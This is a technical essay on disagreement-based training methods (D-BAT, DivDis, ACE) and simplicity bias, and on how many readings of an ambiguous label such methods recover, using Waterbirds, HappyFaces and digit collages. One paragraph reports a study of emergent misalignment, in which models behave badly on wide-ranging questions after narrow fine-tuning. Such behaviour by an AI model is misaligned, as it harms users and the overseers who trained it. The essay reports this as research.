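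Grouping functions by their answers on a sample of unlabelled images hides any difference that shows only on images outside the sample. Suppose one reading calls every smile happy and another excludes forced smiles, and that forced smiles make up one in 1,000 of the images the program will meet in use. A random sample of 1,000 of those images has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no forced smile. The two readings would then fall in the same group, and a method could cover every group without separating the two readings. If the unlabelled images come from a source with no forced smiles, such as a collection of candid photographs, a larger sample from that source won't help.

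Lee and colleagues see an advantage in this, since users can specify which differences matter most to them by choosing the unlabelled data. That is a fair defence when users know which unusual cases to expect and can collect examples of them, but a user who has not thought of forced smiles won't know to collect examples of those.

The grouping can also separate functions that nobody would call different readings. Two heads may both sort by word, but if one misreads a single blurred letter, they fall into different groups. In a simple count, they would score as highly as a pair in which one head sorts by smile and the other by word.

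### Repeated training covers slowly

Retraining a network from new random starts amounts to drawing readings from a lottery in which some have much better odds than others. Chen and colleagues work out how slowly such a lottery covers a list. A reading with probability p on each draw appears at least once in N draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If K favourites together take a share α of the draws, the expected number of different readings after N draws is at most

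K + N(1 − α)

If training produces the same reading 99% of the time, 100 runs will produce at most two different readings on average, however many fit the labels. A reading that comes up once in 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in those 100.

This fits the collages, where all 32 copies of the classifier relied on the handwritten digit, but that result doesn't prove the other readings were unreachable. If 9% of runs produced one of the other readings, a set of 32 runs would still miss them all about one time in 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the odds rather than draw more often, and they mention steering away from what has already come up as one way to do this. Disagreement training does something similar for classifiers.

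### How far yes/no heads can disagree

Yes/no labels limit how much several heads can differ. Two heads can give opposite answers on every unlabelled example, but if there are three, at least two must give the same answer on each one.

If a of K heads output "happy" for an image and the other K − a do not, then a(K − a) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. This number is largest when the heads split as evenly as possible. For three heads, the most even split is two against one, so two of the three pairs disagree. The largest possible average disagreement is therefore 1 for two heads, 2/3 for three or four, 3/5 for five, and about 0.53 for 20, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of heads grows.

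D-BAT, which rewards total disagreement, runs into this limit at the third head. Suppose the first two heads give opposite and fully confident answers on an image, and D-BAT penalises the third for agreeing with either. If the third head gives "happy" a probability of p, its penalty on that image is

−log p − log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1/2. The loss therefore pushes the third head to be undecided on every image where the first two conflict, and an undecided head gives no reading of the label. This may partly explain why D-BAT gained nothing from extra heads when Benoit and colleagues tried them on photographs of birds.

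DivDis allows more heads because it requires independence. On four images, three heads can each call two images happy and still be independent of one another if one picks images 1 and 2, another 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4. In general, at most n − 1 heads can each call half of n images happy and be independent of one another. (Written as lists of +1 and −1, their answers are at right angles to one another and to a list of ones, and n-dimensional space has only n directions that are all at right angles.) For 100 images the maximum is 99 heads, which is plenty for a person to compare but a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways to label the images.

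### Seven diverse heads that are no better than guessing

A few heads can't cover all the patterns, and Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee that a set of heads will contain one close to the intended reading. For n unlabelled examples, they construct 2n − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most half the examples, but none is right on more than half.

For n = 4, suppose images A and B are smiling faces marked SAD, images C and D are unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, and the user means the smile. The intended answers are then yes, yes, no, no. Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible answer patterns, eight contain an even number of yeses, and any two of those eight differ on at least two images. The eight include the intended pattern and seven others.

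| Head | A | B | C | D | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word | no | no | yes | yes | 0 of 4 |
| Needs both smile and word | no | no | no | no | 2 of 4 |
| Accepts either smile or word | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 of 4 |
| Mixed | yes | no | yes | no | 2 of 4 |
| Mixed | yes | no | no | yes | 2 of 4 |
| Mixed | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 4 |
| Mixed | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 4 |

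All seven heads could fit the labelled data, and no two of them agree on more than two images. A user who received all seven would still do no better than a coin toss. The four mixed heads follow neither the smile nor the word. They might depend on a third feature, or on no feature a person could name.

The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2n yes/no sequences of length n in which any two differ in at least half their places. Flipping the same positions in every sequence preserves these differences, so one sequence can always be made to match the intended answers. Removing it leaves 2n − 1 diverse heads that are no better than guessing. The code exists when n is a power of two and for many other multiples of four, including 100, so 100 images allow 199 such heads. Adding one more head without breaking the limit on agreement would make the set complete, but it would guarantee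 only 55% accuracy from the best head.

The problem remains with more than two labels. Benoit and colleagues extend the result to any prime number q of labels when the number of examples is a power of q. With three labels and nine examples, there can be 26 heads such that any two agree on at most three examples and each is right on at most three.

These proofs show that bad sets exist, but not that training ever produces one. In practice, two heads have often been enough to find the intended reading. Benoit and colleagues infer that the biases of the network and its training, rather than disagreement, steer the heads towards useful rules. This seems right, and it means that success on one label is weak evidence about another, because those biases may not favour the reading that the next user intends.

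### ACE with more than two heads

ACE trains the heads to disagree in every possible pattern, and the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of heads. With F heads, there are 2ᶠ patterns of answers to a single image, and at least two heads disagree in all but two of them (all yes and all no). Daniels and colleagues define ACE for any number of heads, with one list of images for each of the 2ᶠ − 2 patterns of disagreement. By default, they divide the assumed bound on the mix rate evenly among the lists and round the length of each list down to a whole number.

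With five heads, there are 30 patterns. If the bound is 10% and a batch contains 128 unlabelled images, each list should hold 128 × 0.1 / 30 ≈ 0.43 images. This rounds down to zero, so every list is empty and the disagreement term has no effect on training.

| Heads | Patterns of disagreement | Images per list, bound 10% | Images per list, bound 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
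| 4 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 62 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 126 | 0 | 0 |

Daniels and colleagues did not run into this problem because they trained only two heads, on batches of 64 or 128 unlabelled images. Larger batches would postpone it to a higher number of heads. With five heads and a bound of 10%, each batch needs at least 300 images to put a single image on each list.

The variant of ACE that uses a single list avoids the rounding. For a batch of 128 and a bound of 10%, it keeps the 13 most probable combinations of an image and a pattern. But it doesn't require every pattern to occur. Suppose the first of five heads sorts by smile and the other four sort by word. If the batch contains at least 13 conflicting images, the 13 combinations can all come from the two patterns in which the first head disagrees with the other four. The loss on the unlabelled data can then be zero even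 though the five heads have learned only two readings.

The even split has the opposite fault, since it can require patterns of disagreement that don't exist. Suppose one head detects the smile, another detects the word, and a third outputs yes only when both are present. When smile and word conflict, the third head always outputs no, so only two of the six patterns occur. The other four lists would fill with wrong entries, and ACE would penalise three good readings.

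### The objection from gerrymandered readings

Most of the patterns counted above are arbitrary and match no concept. If nobody could ever mean such a pattern by "happy", a method loses nothing by missing it, and the enormous number of patterns is no reason to worry about coverage.

Among the 1,024 patterns on ten conflicting images, each image counts as happy in exactly 512, so the complete set gives no hint about how to classify any of them. Armstrong made a related point on AXRP, comparing the growing number of possible extrapolations to the atoms in a room. The number of arrangements grows very quickly as atoms are added, but physicists cope by simplifying and taking statistical averages, and he saw no reason why people couldn't do the same with values.

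The objection succeeds against the largest counts, but someone still has to say which readings are natural. Physicists can average over atoms because they know which quantities they want, such as temperature and pressure. People disagree about whether happiness is felt pleasure or satisfied preference, and an average over readings would need a weight for each. The form of a rule does not settle which readings are natural either. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Nelson Goodman, who invented the word, pointed out that a speaker brought up on "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

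One could count only the rules that a network learns readily. Benoit and colleagues measure this with an agreement score. They train two copies of a network from different random starts on the same labelling and check how often the copies agree on new examples. A high score means that the network readily learns a rule that fits the labelling. By this measure, the heads that D-BAT and DivDis find are not arbitrary patterns. But Benoit and colleagues' own experiment with a simple network and ResNet18 relied on the two networks tending to learn different rules from the same images. The list of natural readings would therefore depend on the network, even though what people mean by "happy" does not.

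If human concepts have their boundaries in the gaps between clusters of data, as Daniels and colleagues assume, the data would instead rule out most gerrymandered patterns. This assumption is plausible for a printed word, since few images show something halfway between HAPPY and SAD. It is less plausible for sincere and forced smiles, which may shade into each other in photographs even when the people feel quite different.

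That leaves human judgment, which Armstrong described as very clear about what is relevant. He is probably right that people can reject a gerrymandered rule when they see one, though listing every acceptable rule in advance is much harder. A computer can check that a list of block arrangements is complete, but no such check exists for the meanings of "happy". Even for HappyFaces, which has two features, the benchmark's list omits the cautious rule that requires both features.

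## Why simple features are learned first, even when heads must disagree

An enormous number of rules can fit a set of labels, but training keeps finding the same few. The same is true of disagreement training, because each extra head is the same kind of network, trained in much the same way. How many of the possible readings a method recovers therefore depends on what makes a rule easy for a network to learn.

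### Counting straight pieces

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by its decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier's answer changes. The fewer straight pieces the boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows, the simpler the feature.

Suppose every happy photograph is brighter than a certain level and every other photograph is darker. One cut on the brightness scale separates them. Now suppose the happy photographs are very dark, medium or very bright, and the others fall into the two bands in between. Brightness still predicts the label perfectly, but separating the bands takes four cuts. Shah and colleagues call the second kind of feature a slab, and built artificial data by combining one-cut features with slabs of different complexity.

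They also proved a theorem about the smallest case. One input number equals the label, +1 or −1, so one cut separates the labels. Another is 0 for one label and randomly +1 or −1 for the other, so separating them takes two cuts. The remaining numbers are noise. Either of the first two numbers is enough to predict the label, and a network that used both would be harder to fool with small changes to the input. But a network with one layer of units between input and output, trained in the standard way, almost certainly ends up relying on the one-cut number alone. Its weights on that number exceed those on the two-cut number by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of how many numbers the input contains.

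The averages partly explain this. The two-cut number averages zero for both labels, so increasing its weight in a unit helps very little early in training. The one-cut number has opposite averages for the two labels, so its weights grow at once. By the time the network fits the data, the weights on the two-cut number have hardly changed.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general version for very wide networks. Their proof allows any number of complex features, as long as the features vary independently for a given label. If a single feature can separate the labels with one threshold, and training converges under some technical conditions, the network relies on that feature alone.

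### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues find out which features a trained network uses by shuffling one feature's values among the test examples, so that the feature no longer matches the label. The network relied on that feature if its performance drops to chance, and ignored the feature if its performance stays the same.

In one experiment, each example had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and each feature alone perfectly predicted the label. Shuffling all 249 complex features at once did not change the network's accuracy, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance.

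The same happened with 50,000 images that each joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck, the kind of image that Benoit and colleagues later used. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the four networks classified them with 95.4% accuracy when they were shown alone. The digit is simpler in the intuitive sense, but nobody counted the pieces of its boundary, so the exact definition of simplicity applies only to the artificial data.

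Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the label better. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one feature that predicted the label 95% of the time using a single threshold, and 49 "slab" features that each predicted it perfectly but needed six thresholds. They trained six small networks on 40,000 examples and searched 180 combinations of training settings for each. All six relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. When that feature was removed, the same kinds of network learned the slab features and got almost 100% right.

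Shah and colleagues only conjectured that such extreme results hold beyond their own datasets. Later work supports the general tendency but shows that it is less absolute.

### Simplicity as the length of a description

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the tendency by comparing learning with data compression. Imagine a sender who has to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can transmit a rule and then correct its mistakes. A short rule saves bits at the start, but if it is inaccurate, the corrections add up. For N labelled examples, the cost of a rule p is

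L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the length of rule p in bits. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the sender needs because p predicts less well than the best possible rule. Marty and colleagues propose that a network tends to learn the rule with the lowest total.

Take a 100-bit rule that is right 95% of the time and a 2,000-bit rule that is always right. If the mistakes of the short rule are unpredictable, correcting them costs

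−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits per label

The long rule needs 1,900 more bits at the start but saves 0.286 bits on each example, so it uses fewer bits in total after 1,900 / 0.286 ≈ 6,600 examples. If both rules are perfect, neither needs corrections, so the long rule always uses more bits.

| Labelled examples | 100-bit rule, 95% accurate | 100-bit rule, perfect | 2,000-bit rule, perfect |
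|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 bits | 100 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,532 bits | 100 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,964 bits | 100 bits | 2,000 bits |

When features are completely correlated, two rules of different lengths both fit the training labels perfectly. If the printed word takes fewer bits to describe than the smile, a network trained on HappyFaces should sort by the word, no matter how many labelled images the training set contains.

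The length of a rule isn't visible in a trained network, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly networks learn the rule. They train new networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one feature predicts the label, then add up the extra errors, in bits, that the networks make before learning that feature. A rule is simple in this sense if a network learns it from few examples.

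One test of the theory used coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to tell small digits from large ones. A digit's shape determined its label, apart from some added noise, and its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. Across all the variations tested, the correlation between the predicted and measured switching points was 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts.

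This explanation comes close to saying that networks learn first whatever they learn fastest. Still, learning speeds measured by training on each feature separately do predict which feature a network will use when several are present. Researchers can't use those speeds to rank readings in advance unless they can already name the features and train on them one at a time, so the method doesn't work for readings nobody has thought of.

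### Do the two accounts conflict?

Shah and colleagues found networks that kept relying on a feature that predicted the label 95% of the time, even though perfectly predictive features were available. Marty and colleagues predict that, with enough data, networks will come to rely on the perfect feature instead. Both can be right if the 40,000 examples Shah and colleagues used were too few for that change to happen.

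The simple feature in Shah and colleagues' data was always right on 90% of the examples and carried no information on the other 10%. A rule that can recognise the uncertain cases needs one bit for each of them, which averages 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. The compression theory therefore predicts a switch only if a slab's description is less than about 4,000 bits longer than the simple feature's.

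While a network is still guessing, each label takes about one bit to encode. If the network has to see 10,000 examples before it begins to learn a six-cut slab, the slab's code length is about 10,000 bits, and the simple feature should keep its lead until there are roughly 100,000 examples. The network learned the slabs from 40,000 examples when nothing simpler was present, but that doesn't show that their code length is below 4,000 bits.

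The training results fit this explanation. Several of the six networks got more than 99% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones. They had memorised answers they could not get from the simple feature, which suggests that memorising a few thousand labels was easier for them than learning a slab. Repeating the experiment with far more data would settle the matter by showing whether the networks switch to learning the slab.

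The dispute matters less for disagreement training because it concerns simple features that are imperfectly correlated with the label. When the correlation is complete, both accounts predict that the network stays with the simplest feature.

More data can make networks switch to a feature that works less well on new sources of data. Marty and colleagues added small patterns to the edge of their digit images that revealed which source each image came from, and therefore how colour was related to the label in that source. With a moderate number of examples, networks relied on the shape of the digit. With many more, they switched to the patterns, which predicted the label better but would be useless for images from a new source.

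The word "happy" has a similar problem. Suppose that 1% of the labels are mistakes and that a detailed model of the annotator could predict them all. A rule about feelings would need about 0.08 extra bits per label to encode those mistakes. If the model of the annotator takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the rule about feelings, it gives the shorter total description after about 25,000 labels. A larger set of labels would favour reading "happy" as "what the annotator would call happy".

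### What simplicity is relative to

The number of straight pieces in a boundary depends on how the input is represented. In the brightness example with five bands, if each photograph came with an added number recording whether its band is odd or even, the feature that needed four cuts would need only one. The photographs themselves would be unchanged, but the network would no longer have to find the bands.

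The compression theory has the same dependence built in. Marty and colleagues point out that the length of a rule depends on the learner, because a learning method can contain prior knowledge that makes some rules short to describe. In an experiment by Benoit and colleagues, a simple network and ResNet18 tended to learn different rules from the same images, which shows that the network's design matters in this way.

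Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias without naming features. A network has the bias if it depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs, even though a separate network could do well using only the rest. To test for it, they combine the part of one image that the network uses with the remaining part of another. A network with the bias classifies the combination as it would the first image. They found the bias in networks trained on real photographs, including those in the Waterbirds dataset. The test shows that a network ignores useful information, but not what that information means to a person.

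### Predictive features and available features

A network can come to rely on a feature for two reasons. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls them predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

They generated data from two hidden features and controlled each property separately. They made a feature more available by increasing its strength in the input, and less available by passing it through extra layers of random calculation, which a network would have to undo. They then compared how much a trained network relied on each feature with how much the best possible classifier would.

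When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the available one. When the available feature was strong enough, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks whose units only add and scale their inputs showed almost none, so the bias seems to come from the nonlinear units that make neural networks powerful.

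Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a simplified two-layer network. Let a be the strength of a feature in the input, and let μ measure how far apart the feature's average values are for the two labels, compared with the spread around them. According to the theory, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence if it is only about 1.24 times as strong. When two features are equally predictive, the stronger one always has more influence. The derivation uses several approximations, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

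Size alone can make a feature more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. By the same logic, printing the word in bigger letters in HappyFaces could make it harder for a network to learn the smile.

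The same researchers trained classifiers to judge whether celebrities in photographs were attractive, and varied how often the attractive people smiled. As smiling became a better predictor, accuracy on photographs where smiling and attractiveness conflicted dropped much more than the correlation justified. A smile is easy to extract from a photograph, and it displaced a judgement that depends on the whole face. It would compete in the same way with a reading of "happy" that depends on more than the mouth.

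Engineers can partly change the order in which a model learns features by editing the images. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds with a mismatched background. But to choose these edits, the engineers had to know already that the background was the problem.

Measuring availability helps less with features that the network learns later. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a case in Waterbirds where the network learned one shortcut faster than the intended feature and another more slowly. The measure detected the fast shortcut but missed the slow one. It also gave higher values to shortcuts that matched the true label more closely, so in practice it does not cleanly separate availability from predictivity.

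### How disagreement training uses up its heads

These findings suggest what happens when heads have to disagree. The first head learns the easiest reading that fits the labels. Each later head learns the easiest reading that fits the labels and differs enough from the ones already found. If C(f) is the difficulty of a reading f for a given network, the next head is roughly

the f with the lowest C(f), among readings that fit the labels and differ from every earlier head on at least a share δ of the unlabelled data

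Requiring heads to disagree rules out readings that are too similar to earlier ones, but it doesn't make the remaining readings easier to learn. If the intended reading has several rivals that are easier to learn and sufficiently different from each other, the heads learn all of those rivals first.

Suppose that in HappyFaces, learning the word takes 50 bits, learning the smile takes 300, and estimating how the person feels takes 5,000. These figures are invented, and only their order matters. Suppose also that the word and smile conflict in half of the unlabelled images, and that each new head has to differ from the earlier ones on a quarter of the images.

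The first head sorts by word and the second by smile. A third head could call a picture happy if it has either a smile or the word HAPPY. That rule reuses two features the network can already learn, so it might take 360 bits, and it differs from each of the first two heads on exactly a quarter of the images. A fourth head could require both a smile and the word. A head that sorts by felt pleasure comes fifth at the earliest, and later if the pictures contain other surface features, such as visible teeth or a bright background.

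Surface features take up many heads because they can be combined into many different rules. Two features allow four rules that fit the labels, and three allow 64. Many of the 64 are too similar to count as new heads, but most of the others are probably easier to learn than any rule about feelings.

The actual methods don't follow this recipe exactly. D-BAT rewards disagreement without a fixed threshold, so a harder reading that disagrees more can beat an easier one that disagrees less. DivDis trains its heads together, so no head comes first, and it discourages the either-or rule because that rule's answers reveal a lot about the word. Neither difference makes felt pleasure much more likely to be learned. It tends to be harder to learn than the smile, and because people who smile mostly do feel good, it also tends to agree with the smile more than the printed word does. The images may also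 contain too few exceptions to separate felt pleasure from the smile.

### Evidence that heads follow the order of ease

Pagliardini and colleagues, who designed D-BAT, describe it in similar terms. They aim for a set of readings that is diverse but still simple, and say the best one may lie "somewhere within the top-k simplest hypotheses", where k is some small number. They offer this as intuition and did not measure the simplicity of successive heads, but their results fit it. On digits whose colour matched their shape, a model trained the ordinary way learned the colour and scored 12.3% on test images with random colours, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With D-BAT, the better of two heads scored 90.2%, so the second head had found the shape.

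Ordinary retraining can recover several readings of a label when they are equally simple, but it misses readings that are harder than the simplest one. Shah and colleagues trained several networks on data with many equally simple features, called slabs. Networks with different random starts learned different slabs, and combining five or ten networks raised accuracy from about 75% by roughly 15 or 20 percentage points. When the data included one simpler but noisier feature, which was right 75% of the time, every network relied on it, and combining ten networks left accuracy at 75%.

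Morwani and colleagues found a way to move past that level without unlabelled data. After training a network, they identify the input directions it depends on, remove them from the data and train the next network on what is left, so each network learns the easiest features that remain. Combining the networks made the classifier more robust to random noise, which suggests that the later networks had learned something new. The method has the same limitation, because it reaches a difficult feature only after removing the easier ones.

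The most direct evidence comes from Benoit and colleagues' agreement scores, which measure how consistently a network learns a reading. The pressure to disagree could have pushed diverse heads towards arbitrary answers, which would have lowered their scores. On the original Waterbirds images, these heads scored as follows.

| Reading | Agreement score | Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background |
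|---|---|---|
| Random answers on the unlabelled images | 0.55 | 50.0% |
| Intended reading (the bird) | 0.84 | 100% |
| D-BAT's second head, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| Better of two DivDis heads, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| D-BAT's second head, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| Better of two DivDis heads, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

Without pretraining, the heads found readings that the network learned more consistently than the intended one, but that misclassified most of the birds in the worst combination. Benoit and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other network designs on a collection of small photographs. The intended reading scored 0.80 and 0.76, while the heads scored between 0.85 and 0.90 but classified fewer than 60% of the test images correctly. With ResNet18, the heads scored about as highly as the intended reading but did no better on the test images.

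How consistently a network learns a reading is related to how easily it learns it, but the two are different. These experiments also used only two heads, so they support the claim that early heads follow the network's learning tendencies. It is an extrapolation to say that a long series of heads would continue in order of ease, and tests with many heads can check it.

### When old against new is the easiest difference

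The tendency to learn simpler features first also explains why heads can disagree without using a second feature of the label. In the earlier example, a head sorts by word but reverses some of its answers on the darker unlabelled images. If recognising the word takes 50 bits, recognising darkness takes 20 and combining them takes another 10, this rule takes 80 bits. Recognising the smile takes 300, so the head learns the darkness rule first.

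The effect may appear in an experiment by Pagliardini and colleagues, who trained D-BAT on digits joined to cars and trucks. The better head told cars from trucks with 73.3% accuracy when the unlabelled images also contained cars and trucks, but with only 58.0% accuracy when they contained frogs, cats and other things instead. A head can easily tell a frog from a vehicle, so it could disagree on the frogs without learning how cars differ from trucks. But images of frogs also carry less information about vehicles, which could explain the drop even if the heads took no such shortcut. With clothes in place of vehicles, accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 89.0%.

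Users need unlabelled data that differ from the labelled data, because otherwise the readings never conflict. But any obvious difference unrelated to the label gives the heads an easier way to disagree.

### Pretraining can change the order

The strongest objection to this argument is that which features are easiest to learn isn't fixed. Most networks in use today are pretrained on a large, general dataset before they are trained on the task at hand. Pretraining gives a network ready-made features, much like the extra number that turned four cuts into one. In Marty and colleagues' terms, it has already supplied part of the description, so the network can learn a complex rule from less data.

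On Waterbirds, pretraining on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised the better DivDis head's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 28.9% to 81.3%. The labels and the disagreement loss were the same, but the pretrained network started with features that made birds easier to recognise.

But pretraining helps only if it provides the right features. Benoit and colleagues compared several combinations of network design and pretraining on two datasets, a version of Waterbirds with complete correlation and photographs of household and office objects. The best combination beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points, but no combination was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet was also a poor guide to performance. The most accurate network fell well short of the best in every case, and the third most accurate failed completely with DivDis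 on both datasets.

Pretraining can also make some readings impossible to recover. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that heads that share a fixed, pretrained network can use only the features it passes on. If pretraining has discarded a feature, making the heads disagree cannot recover it.

A good starting point doesn't always prevent simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues took a network that already relied on complex slabs and trained it further on data with an added one-cut feature. Starting this way reduced the bias, but the network still came to rely partly on the new feature. When they started instead from a mix that was at least half random network, it ended up relying on the one-cut feature alone. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet still relied on the backgrounds in Waterbirds more than they should.

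Language models learn from very large amounts of text, so they start with far more features than an image classifier. What they learn first also depends on that text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines small language models that compare pairs of items. The experiments varied how evenly the training text was distributed and tracked, throughout training, how well the frequency, position or value of the items predicted a model's choices. The phases of learning depended on the statistics of the text, so the same network design can find different features easier to learn when its training text changes.

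A model's starting state can also strongly influence which reading it adopts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave badly on a wide range of questions after further training on narrow data. The models' internal activity before that training predicted how badly they would behave on particular questions afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to look for solutions that fitted the data equally well but behaved better, and found no strong ones. They did not use disagreement training, which might have found more. Their result still suggests that a pretrained model can be strongly biased towards one of the readings that fit the data.

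Armstrong's argument about videos of happy people relies on the same effect. A system that already has a good model of people should need few extra bits to describe a goal about their happiness. That seems right, but the order in which the readings are learned depends on their relative description lengths. If pretraining shortens the description of felt pleasure from 5,000 bits to 400, and that of the smile from 300 to 20, the smile is still learned first. A good model of people also shortens the description of what an annotator would say. Felt pleasure will be learned first only if pretraining makes it simpler to describe than its rivals, or if the method removes those rivals in some other way.

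## How many readings the methods have recovered in tests

If easy readings take up all the heads, a method with few heads should miss the hard ones. Researchers can test this by building labelled data that fits several known readings and checking which readings the heads learn. They call the features behind these readings planted cues.

### What counts as finding a reading

A head has recovered a reading if its outputs match that reading on data where the readings disagree. For example, on HappyFaces images with random words, a head that sorts by smile matches the smile every time, while a head that sorts by word matches it half the time.

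Raw accuracy is misleading when some features are harder to recognise than others. If a network trained only to tell blurred cars from blurred trucks gets 70% right, then 65% is a good score for a head. A fairer measure is the share of the attainable gain:

share = (a − c) / (m − c)

Here a is the head's accuracy, c is the accuracy of guessing, and m is the accuracy the same kind of network reaches when only this feature predicts the label. In the example, the share is (65 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 75%.

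A share above one half is a reasonable minimum for saying that a head has found a reading, because a head that mixes two readings can reach one half on both. Suppose a smile and the word HAPPY each appear in half the test images, independently of each other, and a head outputs "happy" whenever an image contains either one. Its output matches the smile on 75% of the images and the word on 75%, which is half the attainable gain for each. No head can exceed 75% on both, because smile and word conflict in half the images and a head can match only one of them there, so its two accuracies add up to at most 150%. This limit is exact only for features that the network detects perfectly, and is a rough guide for others.

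### Tests with two planted readings

The broadest coverage came on the simplest data, points in a plane, where 20 linear DivDis heads spanned the lines that fit the labels. Lee and colleagues also tested two, three and five heads on points in three dimensions, and measured how strongly each head's answers correlated with each dimension. The DivDis heads moved towards relying on single dimensions, while separately trained networks used a roughly equal mix of all three.

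On images, Lee and colleagues used two heads. They mainly measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of features a classifier handles worst. In the version of Waterbirds with complete correlation, a classifier that sorts only by background scores zero, because it gets every mismatched bird wrong. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two networks trained in the ordinary way reached 34.8%, and two trained with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues reached 33.4%. Using extra labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised their score only to 36.0%, since neither had learned to classify by the bird.

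Lee and colleagues repeated the test with other pairs of features. Each row below gives the worst-group accuracy for the intended reading when the rival feature matched the label perfectly in training.

| Intended reading | Rival feature | Ordinary training | DivDis, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
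| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did better in five of the six cases. The exception was wavy hair, which an ordinarily trained model already recognised fairly well. Forcing the heads to differ apparently did more harm than good there.

These scores cover only the intended reading, so they don't show whether the other head learned the rival. Daniels and colleagues scored both readings on birds and celebrities, and found DivDis more accurate on the intended one, even though ordinary training favours the rival. For birds, a user who wanted the background reading would have got a less accurate classifier than the published figures suggest.

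ACE came closer to recovering both. On the original Waterbirds images, it identified 90.7% of the backgrounds without background labels. Daniels and colleagues also trained a version in which one head learned from those labels, and it identified 94.8%. If the labelled version's accuracy is the highest attainable, ACE achieved 91% of the possible gain over chance without the labels, and DivDis achieved 54%. This test is easier because the correlation in these images is incomplete.

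ACE could have recovered at most two readings in its main tests, because each dataset contains two planted readings and Daniels and colleagues trained only two heads. HappyFaces has the same limit, so a perfect score on it would show only that a method can recover two readings.

A rival reading that nobody had planted was harder to remove. Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads on the chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain. They measured how often a classifier ranks a random image of a collapsed lung above a random image without one. For patients without a drain, this rose from 71.7% under ordinary training to 73.7% with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.2%. The chosen head probably relied on the drain a little less, but most of the gap between the two groups remained.

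### Four readings in one collage

The collages of Teney and colleagues are a more demanding test because they contain four planted readings, and the researchers scored all four. Each collage joins four small greyscale pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. In the 51,200 training collages, each picture predicts the label perfectly. There are four test sets of 10,240 collages, one for each picture. In each set, only that picture determines the label, and the other three are random.

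The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and each collage was scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. That leaves 8 by 8 pixels for each picture, which is enough to recognise a handwritten digit but very little for a truck. To find the attainable accuracy for each picture, Teney and colleagues trained the same kind of network on collages in which only that picture predicted the label. They then trained sets of 8 to 96 models with their gradient penalty and recorded the best accuracy in each set for each picture. The table gives those accuracies, averaged over five runs, with the share of the attainable gain in brackets.

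| Models | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable accuracy | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | |
| 32, ordinary training | 99.7% (100%) | 50.0% (0%) | 51.2% (4%) | 50.1% (1%) | 26% |
| 8, gradient penalty | 97.3% (95%) | 82.1% (81%) | 59.6% (35%) | 55.8% (31%) | 61% |
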